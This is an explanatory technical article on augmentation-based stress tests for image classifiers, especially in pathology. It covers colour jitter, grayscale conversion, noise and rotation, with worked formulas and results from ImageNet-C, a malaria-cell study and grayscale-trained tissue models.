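# Augmentation-based stress tests for image classifiers: colour jitter, grayscale, noise, rotation and stain perturbation

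## What is an augmentation-based stress test, and what does it stand in for?

An augmentation-based stress test checks how an image classifier performs when the look of its input changes. The tester uses a program to alter expert-labelled images (shifting or removing colours, adding noise, rotating the image or simulating a different dye) and measures how the classifier's answers change. The alterations stand in for differences in equipment and procedure between the place where developers built the classifier and the places where people will use it.

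An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to a category, such as "contains tumour" for a patch of tissue or "toucan" for a photograph, usually by computing a score. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled images, then estimate its accuracy on labelled images they held out. In a stress test, the unaltered held-out images are called the clean test set. Accuracy on the clean test set holds for similar images, but later images may differ. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Some shifts come from the subject matter, as when one hospital's patients are older or sicker than another's. Others come from technical variation, meaning differences caused by how an image was prepared or recorded and unrelated to what it shows. An augmentation-based stress test is meant to imitate technical variation.

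### From tissue to image file

Nearly every step in making a microscope image of tissue introduces technical variation. Laboratory staff fix a biopsy in formalin, remove the water with a series of alcohol baths, clear the alcohol with xylene and embed the tissue in paraffin. They then cut the block into sections, typically no more than 6 micrometres thick. Tissue that thin is almost transparent, so they stain it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), a pair of dyes that colour nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence and lists what alters the final colour: dye concentration, the proportion of mordant (the salt that binds the dye to the tissue), pH, oxidation and staining time. Leaving tissue in formalin too long can also affect the colour. Pathologists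 differ in the result they want, since some like a darker background and others prefer a clean one with sharp nuclei. Laboratories rarely record their exact settings, so it is nearly impossible to recover them for an archived slide.

A whole-slide scanner then turns the glass slide into a file. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these scanners, and its *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016) divides the imaging chain into components, including the light source, optics, sensor, processing software, software that stitches sub-images together and file format. The FDA asks manufacturers how much the lamp's intensity and spectrum will vary while scanning one slide, over a working day and over the device's life. Differences between scanners are easier to see. Xu and colleagues point to MITOS-ATYPIA-14, a public collection of breast-cancer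 slides that were each scanned on two machines. One machine produced images with an overall pink hue and the other produced images with a purple tone, from the same glass and dye.

Inoue and Yagi (2020), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, list five major causes of colour variation: specimen thickness, staining, scanner, viewer and display. Only the first three can affect a classifier, because it works on the stored file, while the viewing software and display affect what a pathologist sees on screen. *Machine Learning Methods for Histopathological Image Analysis* (2018) mentions other problems, such as wrinkled tissue, dust, blur from uneven sections and marks from a coloured pen. None of the five perturbations in this family imitates a fold or a pen mark.

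### Freezing the model and altering the images

The tester freezes the model's parameters and records its answers on the clean test set. The tester then applies a perturbation, a programmed change, to each test image while keeping its label, and compares the model's answers on the altered images with those on the clean ones. Testers usually repeat this at several strengths of the same perturbation, called severities. One reason for the test is that models that score equally well on clean images can behave differently on altered ones, a problem known as underspecification.

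A classifier's answers on altered images can be compared with the true labels or with its answers on the original images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines a measure for each comparison. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its label and c for a corruption from some set C. Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions in C, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, so it measures accuracy on altered images. Perturbation robustness is the average probability that f(c(x)) = f(x), which measures whether the answer stays the same, right or wrong. A useless classifier can therefore have perfect perturbation robustness, for example by outputting "benign" for every image.

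The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. In practice, Hendrycks and Dietterich weight their corruption types equally, and they probably had no alternative, since nobody has counts of how often corruptions such as frost occur. Both definitions describe average behaviour. Adversarial testing, a separate field, searches for the small change that most harms one particular model. A stress test applies the same set of transformations to every model, so it may well miss the worst case.

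The same code can serve in training, where developers call it augmentation. They show the model altered copies of its training images so that it learns to disregard the alteration. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) divide work on staining into methods for developing models and methods for evaluating them. They argue that evaluation has fallen behind just as it became more necessary. Most pathology groups no longer train their own image encoder. They take a pathology foundation model, a large encoder that a well-resourced institution pretrained on tissue images, leave it frozen and train a small classifier on its output. Stain augmentation then has less influence, because the encoder has already fixed which features the classifier receives. Even a buyer who receives the finished system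 as a black box can still test it.

### Three premises

The tester wants to know how a model would fare with another laboratory's slides, and has only its results on edited copies of the slides at hand. Getting from the results to the conclusion takes three premises:

1. The perturbation resembles a real technical change.
2. The perturbation is label-preserving: it leaves the correct answer unchanged and still recoverable from the image.
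3. The model's response to the perturbation resembles its response to the real change.

Each can fail while the others hold.

An augmentation stops resembling real variation when it produces images that no working laboratory would. Measurements from real slides help prevent this. Schoenpflug and colleagues took their simulated staining conditions from PLISM, a dataset of 46 human tissue types under 13 staining conditions and 13 imaging devices. They excluded two of the staining conditions because overnight exposure to haematoxylin gave what they considered an unrealistically intense stain. Even real slides can therefore fall outside the range worth simulating, and someone has to judge where that range ends.

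An augmentation can fail to preserve a label because it changes the correct answer, as when a half turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9, or because it removes the evidence for that answer, as when heavy blur wipes out a small parasite. A label can also become wrong when the image is transformed but its annotations are not. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested object detectors, which mark where things are in a photograph. One of their operators, Elastic Transform, stretches and compresses parts of the picture but leaves the reference boxes where they were. A detector could find every object and still score lower, and Becker and colleagues warn that the measured drop combines real damage with this mismatch.

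The premise about the model's response is the hardest to check by looking. An altered image can look right to a pathologist and keep its label while the classifier relies on a feature the program didn't change. A new scanner may change colour, sharpness and compression together, whereas a hue shift changes only hue. Becker and colleagues give the example of a detector that works on a benchmark's Gaussian blur but may still fail when the camera moves or the lens is out of focus, though the images look much alike. Their argument rests more on optics than on measurement, but their experiment on 5,000 photographs gives it some support, since simulated camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the conventional operators did not represent well. Because those faults were also simulated, a direct check still requires two images of the same specimen, one from the real second scanner and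 one produced by the program.

### What each perturbation imitates

| Perturbation | What the program does | Stage of image formation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | Shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random | Scanner lamp, sensor and colour processing |
| Grayscale conversion | Discards hue and saturation, keeps light and dark | None in routine slide scanning; tests reliance on colour |
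| Added noise | Adds a random value to each pixel | Sensor, especially in low light |
| Rotation | Turns the image | None in the scanner; tests reliance on orientation |
| Stain perturbation | Changes the strength or colour of each dye separately | Staining: dye concentration, pH, time |

Unlike the other tests, grayscale conversion and rotation do not simulate likely equipment faults in slide images. Slide scanners record colour, so converting a slide image to grayscale shows instead how much of a classifier's performance depended on colour. Tissue has no top or bottom and lands on the glass at an arbitrary angle, so if a diagnosis changes when the image is rotated, the model is at fault, whatever the equipment. In photographs, rotation can simulate a tilted camera.

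Colour jitter and stain perturbation can both leave an image too pink, so sorting tests by appearance alone would group them together. In May 2026, Becker and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that also records the cause. It classifies each degradation by its main visual effect, such as noise, blur or a colour change, and by the stage where it mainly arises: the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, or data transfer through the system. Combining the two yields twelve groups. Noise falls under the sensor in most cases; changes of saturation and contrast, rotation and JPEG compression fall under processing; and brightening can fall under either the environment or processing. Becker and colleagues use "causal" to mean only where in the pipeline a degradation comes from, and they place mixed cases by convention.

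The gain is clearest when a batch of slides looks too pink. A longer bath in eosin deepens the pink where eosin binds and should leave the nuclei mostly unchanged. A white-balance error in the scanner tints everything, including nuclei and bare glass. A classifier that depends on nuclear colour might tolerate the extra eosin but fail under the white-balance error, and a single score for "colour" would average the two results. The remedies also differ, since the first problem requires a change to the staining and the second requires recalibrating the scanner. Becker and colleagues built their scheme for cameras, and it has no stage for staining. The closest is the environment stage, which includes fog and snow, but staining fits poorly there. For tissue, the scheme needs at least one more stage before the light reaches the lens.

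### ImageNet-C

These suites usually apply a fixed list of perturbations at graded severities, a format that owes most to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Researchers had already used simple distortions to test classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite one group that defeated Google's image-recognition service with impulse noise and another that compared networks with people on noisy and blurred pictures. But each study chose its own distortions, and a common set was meant to stop researchers from changing the criteria or reporting only favourable results.

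ImageNet-C consists of 15 corruptions at 5 severities, 75 in all, which its makers applied to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand object categories. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression

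Hendrycks and Dietterich name a real-world cause for most of the corruptions. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can produce impulse noise. Their grouping is less consistent, because "weather" is named after a cause and "blur" after an appearance. Becker and colleagues classify brightness under illumination instead of weather.

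Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, and to say so if they did, but allowed ordinary cropping and mirroring. They scored each network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but they found negligible change in how much corruption raised a network's error above its own clean error. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and rotation is one of the changes. Neither set includes grayscale conversion or stain changes.

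### A current suite: malaria cells

Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, report a small, complete stress test from August 2026. Their classifier sorts images of single red blood cells, from smears stained with Giemsa (a dye mixture for blood), into parasitized and uninfected. It uses a fixed program and a random forest rather than a neural network. The program evens out the colour balance, looks for spots darker than their surroundings and computes five numbers, such as the area and colour saturation of the largest spot. The random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the cell. Al Kafi and colleagues trained the classifier on 160 patients, froze it, and applied seven perturbations at two severities each to 5,643 cells from 40 other patients. Every altered image went through the whole pipeline, including colour correction. Below, sensitivity is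 the share of parasitized cells that the classifier correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfected cells that it correctly identifies. Both figures for unaltered images are calculated from the study's counts of correct and incorrect answers.

| Perturbation | Setting | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.3 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| Brightness | ×0.7 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 97.8 |
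| Brightness | ×1.3 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 93.8 |
| Contrast | ×0.7 | 51.5 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Contrast | ×1.3 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| Hue shift | 10° | 94.2 | 92.5 | 96.0 |
| Hue shift | 20° | 94.5 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 5 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 15 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| JPEG compression | quality 30 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| JPEG compression | quality 10 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
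| Gaussian blur | σ = 1 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 3 | 55.0 | 95.2 | 12.7 |
| Reduced resolution | 64 pixels | 92.8 | 89.2 | 96.6 |
| Reduced resolution | 32 pixels | 58.6 | 97.0 | 18.1 |

Performance changes little in most rows of the table, but it collapses under reduced contrast, strong blur and the lowest resolution. In all three cases, the classifier labels almost every cell parasitized. The stronger noise lowers accuracy by only two points but raises the number of missed parasitized cells from 239 to about 370. Heavier JPEG compression does less harm than lighter compression, so a higher severity setting does not always make a test harder.

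Al Kafi and colleagues attribute the collapses to the pipeline's dependence on local contrast. Without that contrast, they say, the program finds spurious spots all over the cell. Their formulas suggest another possible explanation. The program separates the cell from its black surround by keeping every pixel brighter than 10 on a scale of 255. If the contrast function pulls values towards mid-grey, as is common, a reduction to 0.7 lifts black to about 38. The program would then treat the surround as part of the cell and could count its dark border as one enormous spot. Blur and low resolution might have the same effect by smearing the cell's edge into the surround. Dimming, which leaves black at zero, did no harm. The study does not test this explanation. If it is right, the worst result in the table is weak evidence about pale smears, because the black surround comes from the software that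 cropped the cells, and a microscope with poor contrast would not lighten it. The test would then not resemble the condition it stands in for, and this can't be seen from the accuracy figure alone.

The suite does not include grayscale conversion, rotation or separate changes to each dye. All of its images come from one public dataset with one set of staining and imaging conditions. Al Kafi and colleagues say that such a test does not substitute for images from different microscopes, cameras, staining batches or laboratories, and they do not treat their results as evidence that the classifier would work elsewhere.

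## What do colour jitter and grayscale conversion test?

Colour jitter and grayscale conversion test how much a classifier's predictions depend on the colours in an image. They are easy to run because they need only the image. But neither closely reproduces a real scanner's colour errors, and a drop in accuracy under grayscale can have several causes.

### How colour jitter works

A colour image file stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A common tool for altering them is ColorJitter, a function in torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch deep-learning framework. It applies four operations to the whole image, each with a randomly drawn factor. Below, x is one of a pixel's three numbers and x′ is its new value.

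- Brightness: x′ = bx. A factor b of 0.7 darkens the image and 1.3 brightens it.
- Contrast: x′ = m + c(x − m), where m is the average grey level of the whole image. A factor c below 1 pulls every value towards m.
- Saturation: x′ = g + s(x − g), where g is the pixel's own grey level. A factor s below 1 dulls the colour, and s = 0 gives a grayscale image.
- Hue: the program converts the pixel to HSV (hue, saturation, value), where hue is an angle on a colour wheel and value is the largest of the three numbers. It adds the same angle to every pixel's hue and converts back.

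In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color*, a brightness setting of 0.3 means that the brightness factor b is drawn uniformly from 0.7 to 1.3. Contrast and saturation work the same way. The hue setting can go up to 0.5, which allows a half turn of the colour wheel in either direction. The function applies the four operations in a random order each time.

The order of the adjustments matters mainly because of clipping. Brightness, contrast and saturation can all push a value above 255 or below 0, and the program then sets it to the nearest limit. For example, brightening a pale pink pixel, (230, 170, 200), by a factor of 1.3 gives (299, 221, 260), which clips to (255, 221, 255). Red and blue are now equal, so the pink has become magenta, and darkening the image afterwards won't restore it. Halving the saturation after brightening gives about (245, 228, 245), while halving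 it before brightening gives about (255, 235, 254). Without clipping, brightness, contrast and saturation would give the same result in any order, but the order of the hue adjustment would still matter, because rotating the hue changes a pixel's grey level, which the contrast and saturation formulas use.

Colour jitter also differs between libraries. According to the documentation of Kornia, another image library, its contrast function follows a different convention from torchvision's and gives different output. The output of *icevision_ColorJitter* also differs from torchvision's, according to its help page, partly because the underlying programs convert to HSV by different formulas. To make a result repeatable, a tester should therefore fix the order and the factors, and report the library and its version.

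### Which real faults colour jitter resembles

Brightness jitter most closely matches a real fault, because a dimmer lamp or a shorter exposure reduces the light at every pixel in the same proportion. The brightness factor is easy to misread, though, because image files usually store brightness on a curve instead of in proportion to the light. With a typical curve, multiplying the stored values by 0.7 is equivalent to cutting the light to a little under half its original level.

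Real scanners cause errors of this kind. *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading* describes a prostate-cancer model tested on images of the same glass slides from several scanners. The model tended to over-diagnose on two scanners whose images were darker than the baseline, and to under-diagnose on a third whose images were lighter. The scanners also differed in colour, so brightness may not fully explain the errors. But because the two errors are opposite, a tester who draws b at random averages them. It is better to test a darker and a lighter setting separately, as Al Kafi and colleagues did with malaria cells.

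Contrast jitter is a weaker match for scanner variation. A scanner's processing software applies one tone curve to a whole slide, whereas PyTorch computes the average, m, separately for each image it receives, which in pathology is usually a small patch. If a nucleus has a value of 100 and the contrast factor is 0.7, its value rises to 112 in a dense patch with an average of 140, but to 136 in a patch that is mostly bare glass, with an average of 220. The nucleus changes by different amounts depending on its surroundings, which would not happen in a scanner.

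Colour jitter does not test for white-balance errors. A camera sets white balance by scaling red, green and blue separately so that neutral surfaces look neutral. An error in this step tints even bare glass, whereas colour jitter leaves bare glass neutral at every setting. The red, green and blue values of a neutral pixel are equal, so brightness and contrast adjustments change all three equally, and the pixel has no saturation to scale or hue to rotate.

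Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, showed that strong colour casts from wrong white balance harm networks that classify or segment photographs. They argue that existing colour augmentations are poorly suited to modelling such errors. *Deep White Balance Editing* (2020) describes their alternative, which uses a collection of photographs in correctly and incorrectly balanced versions. Given a correctly balanced image, the program finds similar photographs in the collection and computes a colour mapping that makes the image look wrongly balanced. A rougher substitute is to multiply the red and blue channels by slightly different factors, which tints the image.

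Colour jitter also doesn't reproduce some errors in a scanner's colour profile, the table or formula that converts the scanner's raw colours to standard ones. A faulty profile may shift pinks one way and purples another, whereas hue jitter rotates every hue by the same angle.

Large hue rotations produce colours that don't occur on real slides. A half turn changes the pinkish pixel (180, 120, 160) to (120, 180, 140), which is green, and no H&E slide has green tissue. Even icevision's default of 0.2, which on torchvision's scale allows 72° either way, can go too far. The extremes of that range turn the same pixel into a tan (180, 152, 120) or a blue-violet (128, 120, 180) much like haematoxylin-stained nuclei. A classifier that fails on such images may still work on images from every scanner on the market. The malaria test's shifts of 10° and 20° are far more plausible, and programs that alter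 each dye separately also avoid the problem.

### What grayscale conversion removes

The usual grayscale formula is

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Green gets the largest weight because human vision is most sensitive to it. A network built for colour images takes three channels, so the program copies the grey value into all three.

Different colours can have the same grey level. The pinkish pixel (180, 120, 160) gives 53.8 + 70.4 + 18.2 = 142.5. The blue-grey pixel (120, 150, 163) gives 35.9 + 88.1 + 18.6, also about 142.5. If a structure is one of these colours and its surroundings are the other, it disappears from the grey image.

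The grayscale formula determines which differences disappear. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* (Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas in use, and the table applies four of them to the same two pixels. The last row shows the result of setting saturation to zero in HSV.

| Conversion | Formula | Pinkish pixel | Blue-grey pixel |
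|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance (usual) | 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B | 142.5 | 142.5 |
| Luminosity | 0.21R + 0.72G + 0.07B | 135.4 | 144.6 |
| Intensity | (R + G + B) / 3 | 153.3 | 144.3 |
| Luster | (largest + smallest) / 2 | 150.0 | 141.5 |
| HSV value | largest | 180.0 | 163.0 |

The pinkish pixel is darker than the other pixel under the luminosity formula but lighter under the intensity formula. A report of accuracy on grayscale images is therefore incomplete unless it states which formula was used.

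Grayscale conversion also keeps some information about the stain. Srisermphoak and colleagues point out that nuclei consistently come out dark and the surrounding tissue light. A classifier that relies on how dark the nuclei are can pass a grayscale test and still fail on images from a scanner that darkens everything, so the brightness test is still needed.

### Two explanations for a drop

Accuracy may fall on grayscale images because the model relied on an incidental colour cue, or because the conversion removed colour needed for the diagnosis. Only the first is a flaw in the model, since in the second case the perturbation wasn't label-preserving.

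*Beyond Morphology* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) gives two reasons why a classifier may rely on colour. Malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and take up more haematoxylin, so a cancerous patch may really be bluer or darker than a healthy one. But public datasets often merge slides from several hospitals that stain them differently. If most cases of one cancer came from one hospital, a model can learn that hospital's tint instead of the disease. A model may also do badly on grey images simply because it wasn't trained on any, even if the remaining detail would be enough for a diagnosis.

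To separate these explanations, the tester can train a second model on grayscale versions of the same training images, then compare the two models on slides from the original laboratory and a new one, giving each model the kind of image it was trained on. If the grey-trained model matches the colour-trained one at the original laboratory, the task didn't need colour there, and the original drop came from the first model's learned reliance on colour or from unfamiliar input. If the colour-trained model does better, colour helped, but the advantage could come from the disease or from the laboratory. If that advantage persists at the new laboratory, it probably reflects the disease. If it vanishes or reverses, it probably came from colour specific to the original laboratory. Pathologists can also diagnose the grey images to check directly whether the label is still recoverable.

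### Photographs

The early evidence comes from photographs. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), De and Pedersen applied 15 colour changes to 49,101 ImageNet validation pictures and tested networks that others had already trained. They made grayscale pictures by setting saturation to zero in HSV. They also removed colour channels, which leaves a strong colour cast. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each of four networks classified correctly.

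| Network | Original | Grayscale | Drop (points) | Blue channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 57.3 | 15.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 67.4 | 10.9 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 5.1 | 61.6 |

All four networks received the same grey pictures, so each lost the same information. EfficientNet-B7 dropped only five points, so most of the pictures could still be classified without colour. Most of AlexNet's drop must therefore come from the network itself. The same comparison works in pathology. If one good model does nearly as well on grey images as on colour ones, a large drop in another is hard to attribute to missing colour.

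When the networks misclassified images with only the blue channel left, they mostly chose underwater categories such as jellyfish, or night scenes. When De and Pedersen set every hue to zero, which turns everything reddish, the networks favoured categories such as pomegranate, red wine and meat market. They had learned to associate certain overall tints with certain subjects, much as a pathology classifier can learn a hospital's stain.

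Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, followed this up by blending each of 27 flat colours into 50,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the originals. A mid-grey overlay, which fades the picture without tinting it, lowered that only to 81.9%, but a green overlay lowered it to 51.7% and a magenta one to 49.3%. GoogLeNet scored 75.9% on the originals and never fell below 63.9%, so it was much more robust to tints than ResNet-50. The absolute figures may be inflated, because AlexNet scored 71.6% on Hu and Shi's unaltered pictures but 56.7% on De and Pedersen's, which suggests that some of Hu and Shi's pictures came from the networks' own training data. The gap between grey and coloured overlays is still very large. Colour jitter can't tint neutral areas as a coloured overlay does, so a network could pass a colour-jitter test and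 still be vulnerable to a colour cast.

### Tissue models trained in grey

In February 2026, Srisermphoak and colleagues compared networks trained on colour images with networks trained on six grayscale versions of those images: intensity, luster, luminosity, two software implementations of luminance, and their own method, ACSRM, which computes the conversion from relationships between pixels across the colour channels. A stress test doesn't include this comparison between colour-trained and grey-trained models. The study is not itself a stress test, because they did not feed grey images to the colour-trained models.

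The study had four designs. The single-centre design trained and tested on images from one source. The mixed-centre design pooled slides from two Dutch hospitals for training and testing. The cross-scanner design trained on breast-cancer images from an Aperio scanner and tested on the same tissue from a Hamamatsu scanner. The cross-centre design trained on prostate slides from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and tested on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

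The table compares the leading colour and grey models. F1 combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. IoU is the area that both the model and the expert marked, divided by the total area that either marked. Nuclear atypia is a three-level grade of how abnormal the nuclei look.

| Design | Task | Score | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
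| Single-centre | Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Single-centre | Oral epithelium | IoU | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Single-centre | Nuclear atypia | Mean F1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Mixed-centre | Breast metastases | IoU | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Cross-scanner | Nuclear atypia | Mean F1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Cross-centre | Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The single-centre and mixed-centre differences are too small to mean much. In the mixed-centre design, one network scored 0.54 with one implementation of luminance and 0.61 with the other, although both use the same formula. A difference of 0.02 is much smaller than that 0.07 gap. Srisermphoak and colleagues attribute such gaps to software details, but ordinary variation between training runs could also produce them.

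The cross-centre result is much stronger, and the full set of scores is more persuasive than the leading pair. Training three networks on each of six grayscale conversions gave 18 models. Colour had a slight advantage on Karolinska slides, where 15 of the 18 scored lower than the same network trained in colour. On Radboud slides, all 18 scored higher than their colour-trained counterparts, by 0.25 or more. The colour-trained VGG19 found only 6% of the cancerous patches there. This is what we would expect if the colour-trained networks had learned something specific to Karolinska's slides.

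The size of the effect is less certain. The leading grey model scored higher at Radboud (0.78) than at its home site (0.70), so the Radboud patches may have been easier. The 534 test patches came from a few dozen slides at most, and patches from one slide resemble each other. The significance test assumes the patches are independent, so it overstates the certainty. Srisermphoak and colleagues augmented the training data only with flips to expose the networks' sensitivity to colour. Colour augmentation might have narrowed the gap.

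The cross-scanner result is weaker still. The leading grey model had an AUC of 0.62 and the colour model 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the gain came from severe atypia, where the grey model classified 14 of 22 images correctly and the colour model classified 3. But the grey model's F1 for that class was higher on the unfamiliar scanner (0.45) than on the one it was trained on (0.32). That may mean the new scanner's images made the model more likely to predict "severe", much as darker scans led the prostate model to over-diagnose.

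### The case against altering colour

Vijendran, Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *SmartHisto*, trained a model to outline tissue structures, using images augmented with flips, noise and blur. They left out colour changes, arguing that these may hide the effect of staining and so make the final model worse. Their experiments varied several parts of the method but never compared training with and without colour augmentation, so this claim is untested. *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology* (2026) raises a related concern about programs that shift images to a common colour range. It lists changed staining intensity and altered nuclei among the possible side effects.

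Kheiri and colleagues provide the best support for the claim that colour is useful. They trained simple classifiers on colour statistics alone, without shape or texture. The best classifier separated benign from malignant breast tissue with 89% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class). On nine types of colorectal tissue the best score was 74%, where guessing gives 11%. On four subtypes of breast cancer it was only 38%, where guessing gives 25%.

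These figures don't show how much converting images to grayscale would reduce accuracy. The 89% is the best of twelve combinations of features and classifiers, and the features include overall darkness, which grayscale keeps. The scores also don't show whether the classifiers detected disease or differences between hospitals. Kheiri and colleagues report that colour stops being useful for classification at 200× magnification, where the best benign-versus-malignant score was 39%. Guessing would score 50%, and the subtype scores at 200× are almost all the same as those at 100×, so a mistake in the table seems more likely than an effect of magnification.

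Srisermphoak and colleagues measured what happened when colour was missing, so for the tasks they tried, their results are better evidence than the argument against altering colour. Models for prostate cancer, breast metastases and oral epithelium performed about as well without colour. Severe atypia is a possible exception. On the original scanner, the best colour model had an F1 of 0.44 for that class and the best of the leading grey models had 0.32, though there were only 22 test images. Srisermphoak and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not hold for diagnoses that depend on subtle colour. De and Pedersen make the same point about plant disease, where a slight change in a leaf's colour can be the symptom. On such tasks, grayscale conversion removes the evidence for the label, so even a perfect classifier would score badly.

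## What do added noise and rotation test?

Added noise tests how much a classifier relies on fine detail, and rotation tests whether its answer depends on which way up the image is. Some easily overlooked settings can change the results, such as whether the program adds noise before or after shrinking the image and how it fills the corners that rotation leaves empty.

### Three kinds of noise

The three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C imitate different processes in a camera's sensor. In the formulas, x and x′ are again a pixel's old and new colour values.

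- Gaussian noise: x′ = x + n, where n is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It imitates electrical noise in the sensor's circuits, which is about equally strong in dark and bright areas.
- Shot noise, or Poisson noise: x′ = P/k, where P is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean kx. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a sensor element during one exposure varies by chance. The constant k is the number of photons per grey level, so a smaller k gives stronger noise.
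- Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise: the program picks a small share of pixels at random and sets each to 0 or 255. It imitates bit errors and sensor elements that are dead or stuck.

When a sensor element collects N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N. With k = 1, this photon noise has a standard deviation of 15 grey levels on bare glass with a value of 225, and 10 on a dark nucleus with a value of 100. Gaussian noise with σ = 15 is equally strong on the glass but 1.5 times as strong on the nucleus. The two kinds of noise can therefore give different results even if they look equally strong on the background.

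Strong Gaussian noise also darkens very light areas, because pixel values are clipped at the maximum. On pure white glass, clipping removes the positive half of the noise, so noise with σ = 25 makes the glass about 10 grey levels darker on average.

### Noise in a finished file

The three formulas describe a raw sensor signal, but a classifier receives a processed file. Many cameras record only one colour at each sensor element and estimate the other two from neighbouring elements, so an error at one element spreads to the pixels around it. The camera's software may then smooth or sharpen the image, and applies the brightness curve, which strengthens noise in dark areas. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the faint, fine patterns in each block with less precision or drops them. The remaining noise tends to form soft blotches several pixels wide.

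Independent noise added to a finished file is much finer than this. A tester can get somewhat closer to real noise by recompressing the image after adding the noise. Simulating the whole chain would be better, but it needs raw sensor data, which laboratories rarely keep. Strong noise is less likely in slide scanning than in phone photographs or low-dose X-rays, because a scanner has a bright lamp and the specimen doesn't move.

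### Units and resizing

The same noise can appear in one report as 0.02, in another as 5 and in a third as 34. The first two are standard deviations, on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 255. The third is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For noise with standard deviation σ,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(M/σ)

where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means less noise. A standard deviation of 0.02 is 0.02 × 255, or about 5 grey levels, and 20 log₁₀(1/0.02) is 34 dB. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, or 20 dB. The two settings in the malaria test, 5 and 15, correspond to about 34 and 25 dB. Confusing the scales ruins a test: a σ of 5 on the 0-to-1 scale turns the image into static, while a σ of 0.02 on the 0-to-255 scale disappears when the program rounds to whole numbers.

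Resizing also changes the noise. Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by replacing each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average. Four independent errors partly cancel, so their average has variance σ²/4 and standard deviation σ/2. Noise of 0.1 added before resizing therefore reaches the classifier as 0.05 (26 dB), while noise added afterwards stays at 0.1 (20 dB). Averaging 4 by 4 blocks would cut the standard deviation to a quarter. Real noise in a processed file shrinks less, because neighbouring pixels share much of their error, and the shared part doesn't cancel.

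Adding noise to the full-size image resembles sensor noise more closely, while adding it after resizing gives the tester exact control over the network's input. Either choice can be reasonable, but their results are not comparable, so a report should state whether the noise was added before or after resizing.

### Why noise mainly affects fine detail

An image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark stripes. Broad stripes (low spatial frequencies) make up the layout and shading, and narrow ones (high spatial frequencies) make up edges and texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that most of the signal in photographs is at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies. Mild noise can therefore obscure the finest detail while barely affecting the layout.

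Networks can rely heavily on that detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after filtering out the low frequencies. The remaining content was nearly invisible to people, yet the networks classified more than half of the photographs correctly. In another experiment, they added one wave pattern at a time to ordinary test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error for each frequency. A network with standard training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

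Networks that Yin and colleagues trained on noisy images were much more accurate than a standard network under high-frequency noise. But when the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the noise-trained network made more than twice as many errors as the standard one. A good score under Gaussian noise may therefore mean that a network relies on broad patterns, which fog and reduced contrast disturb.

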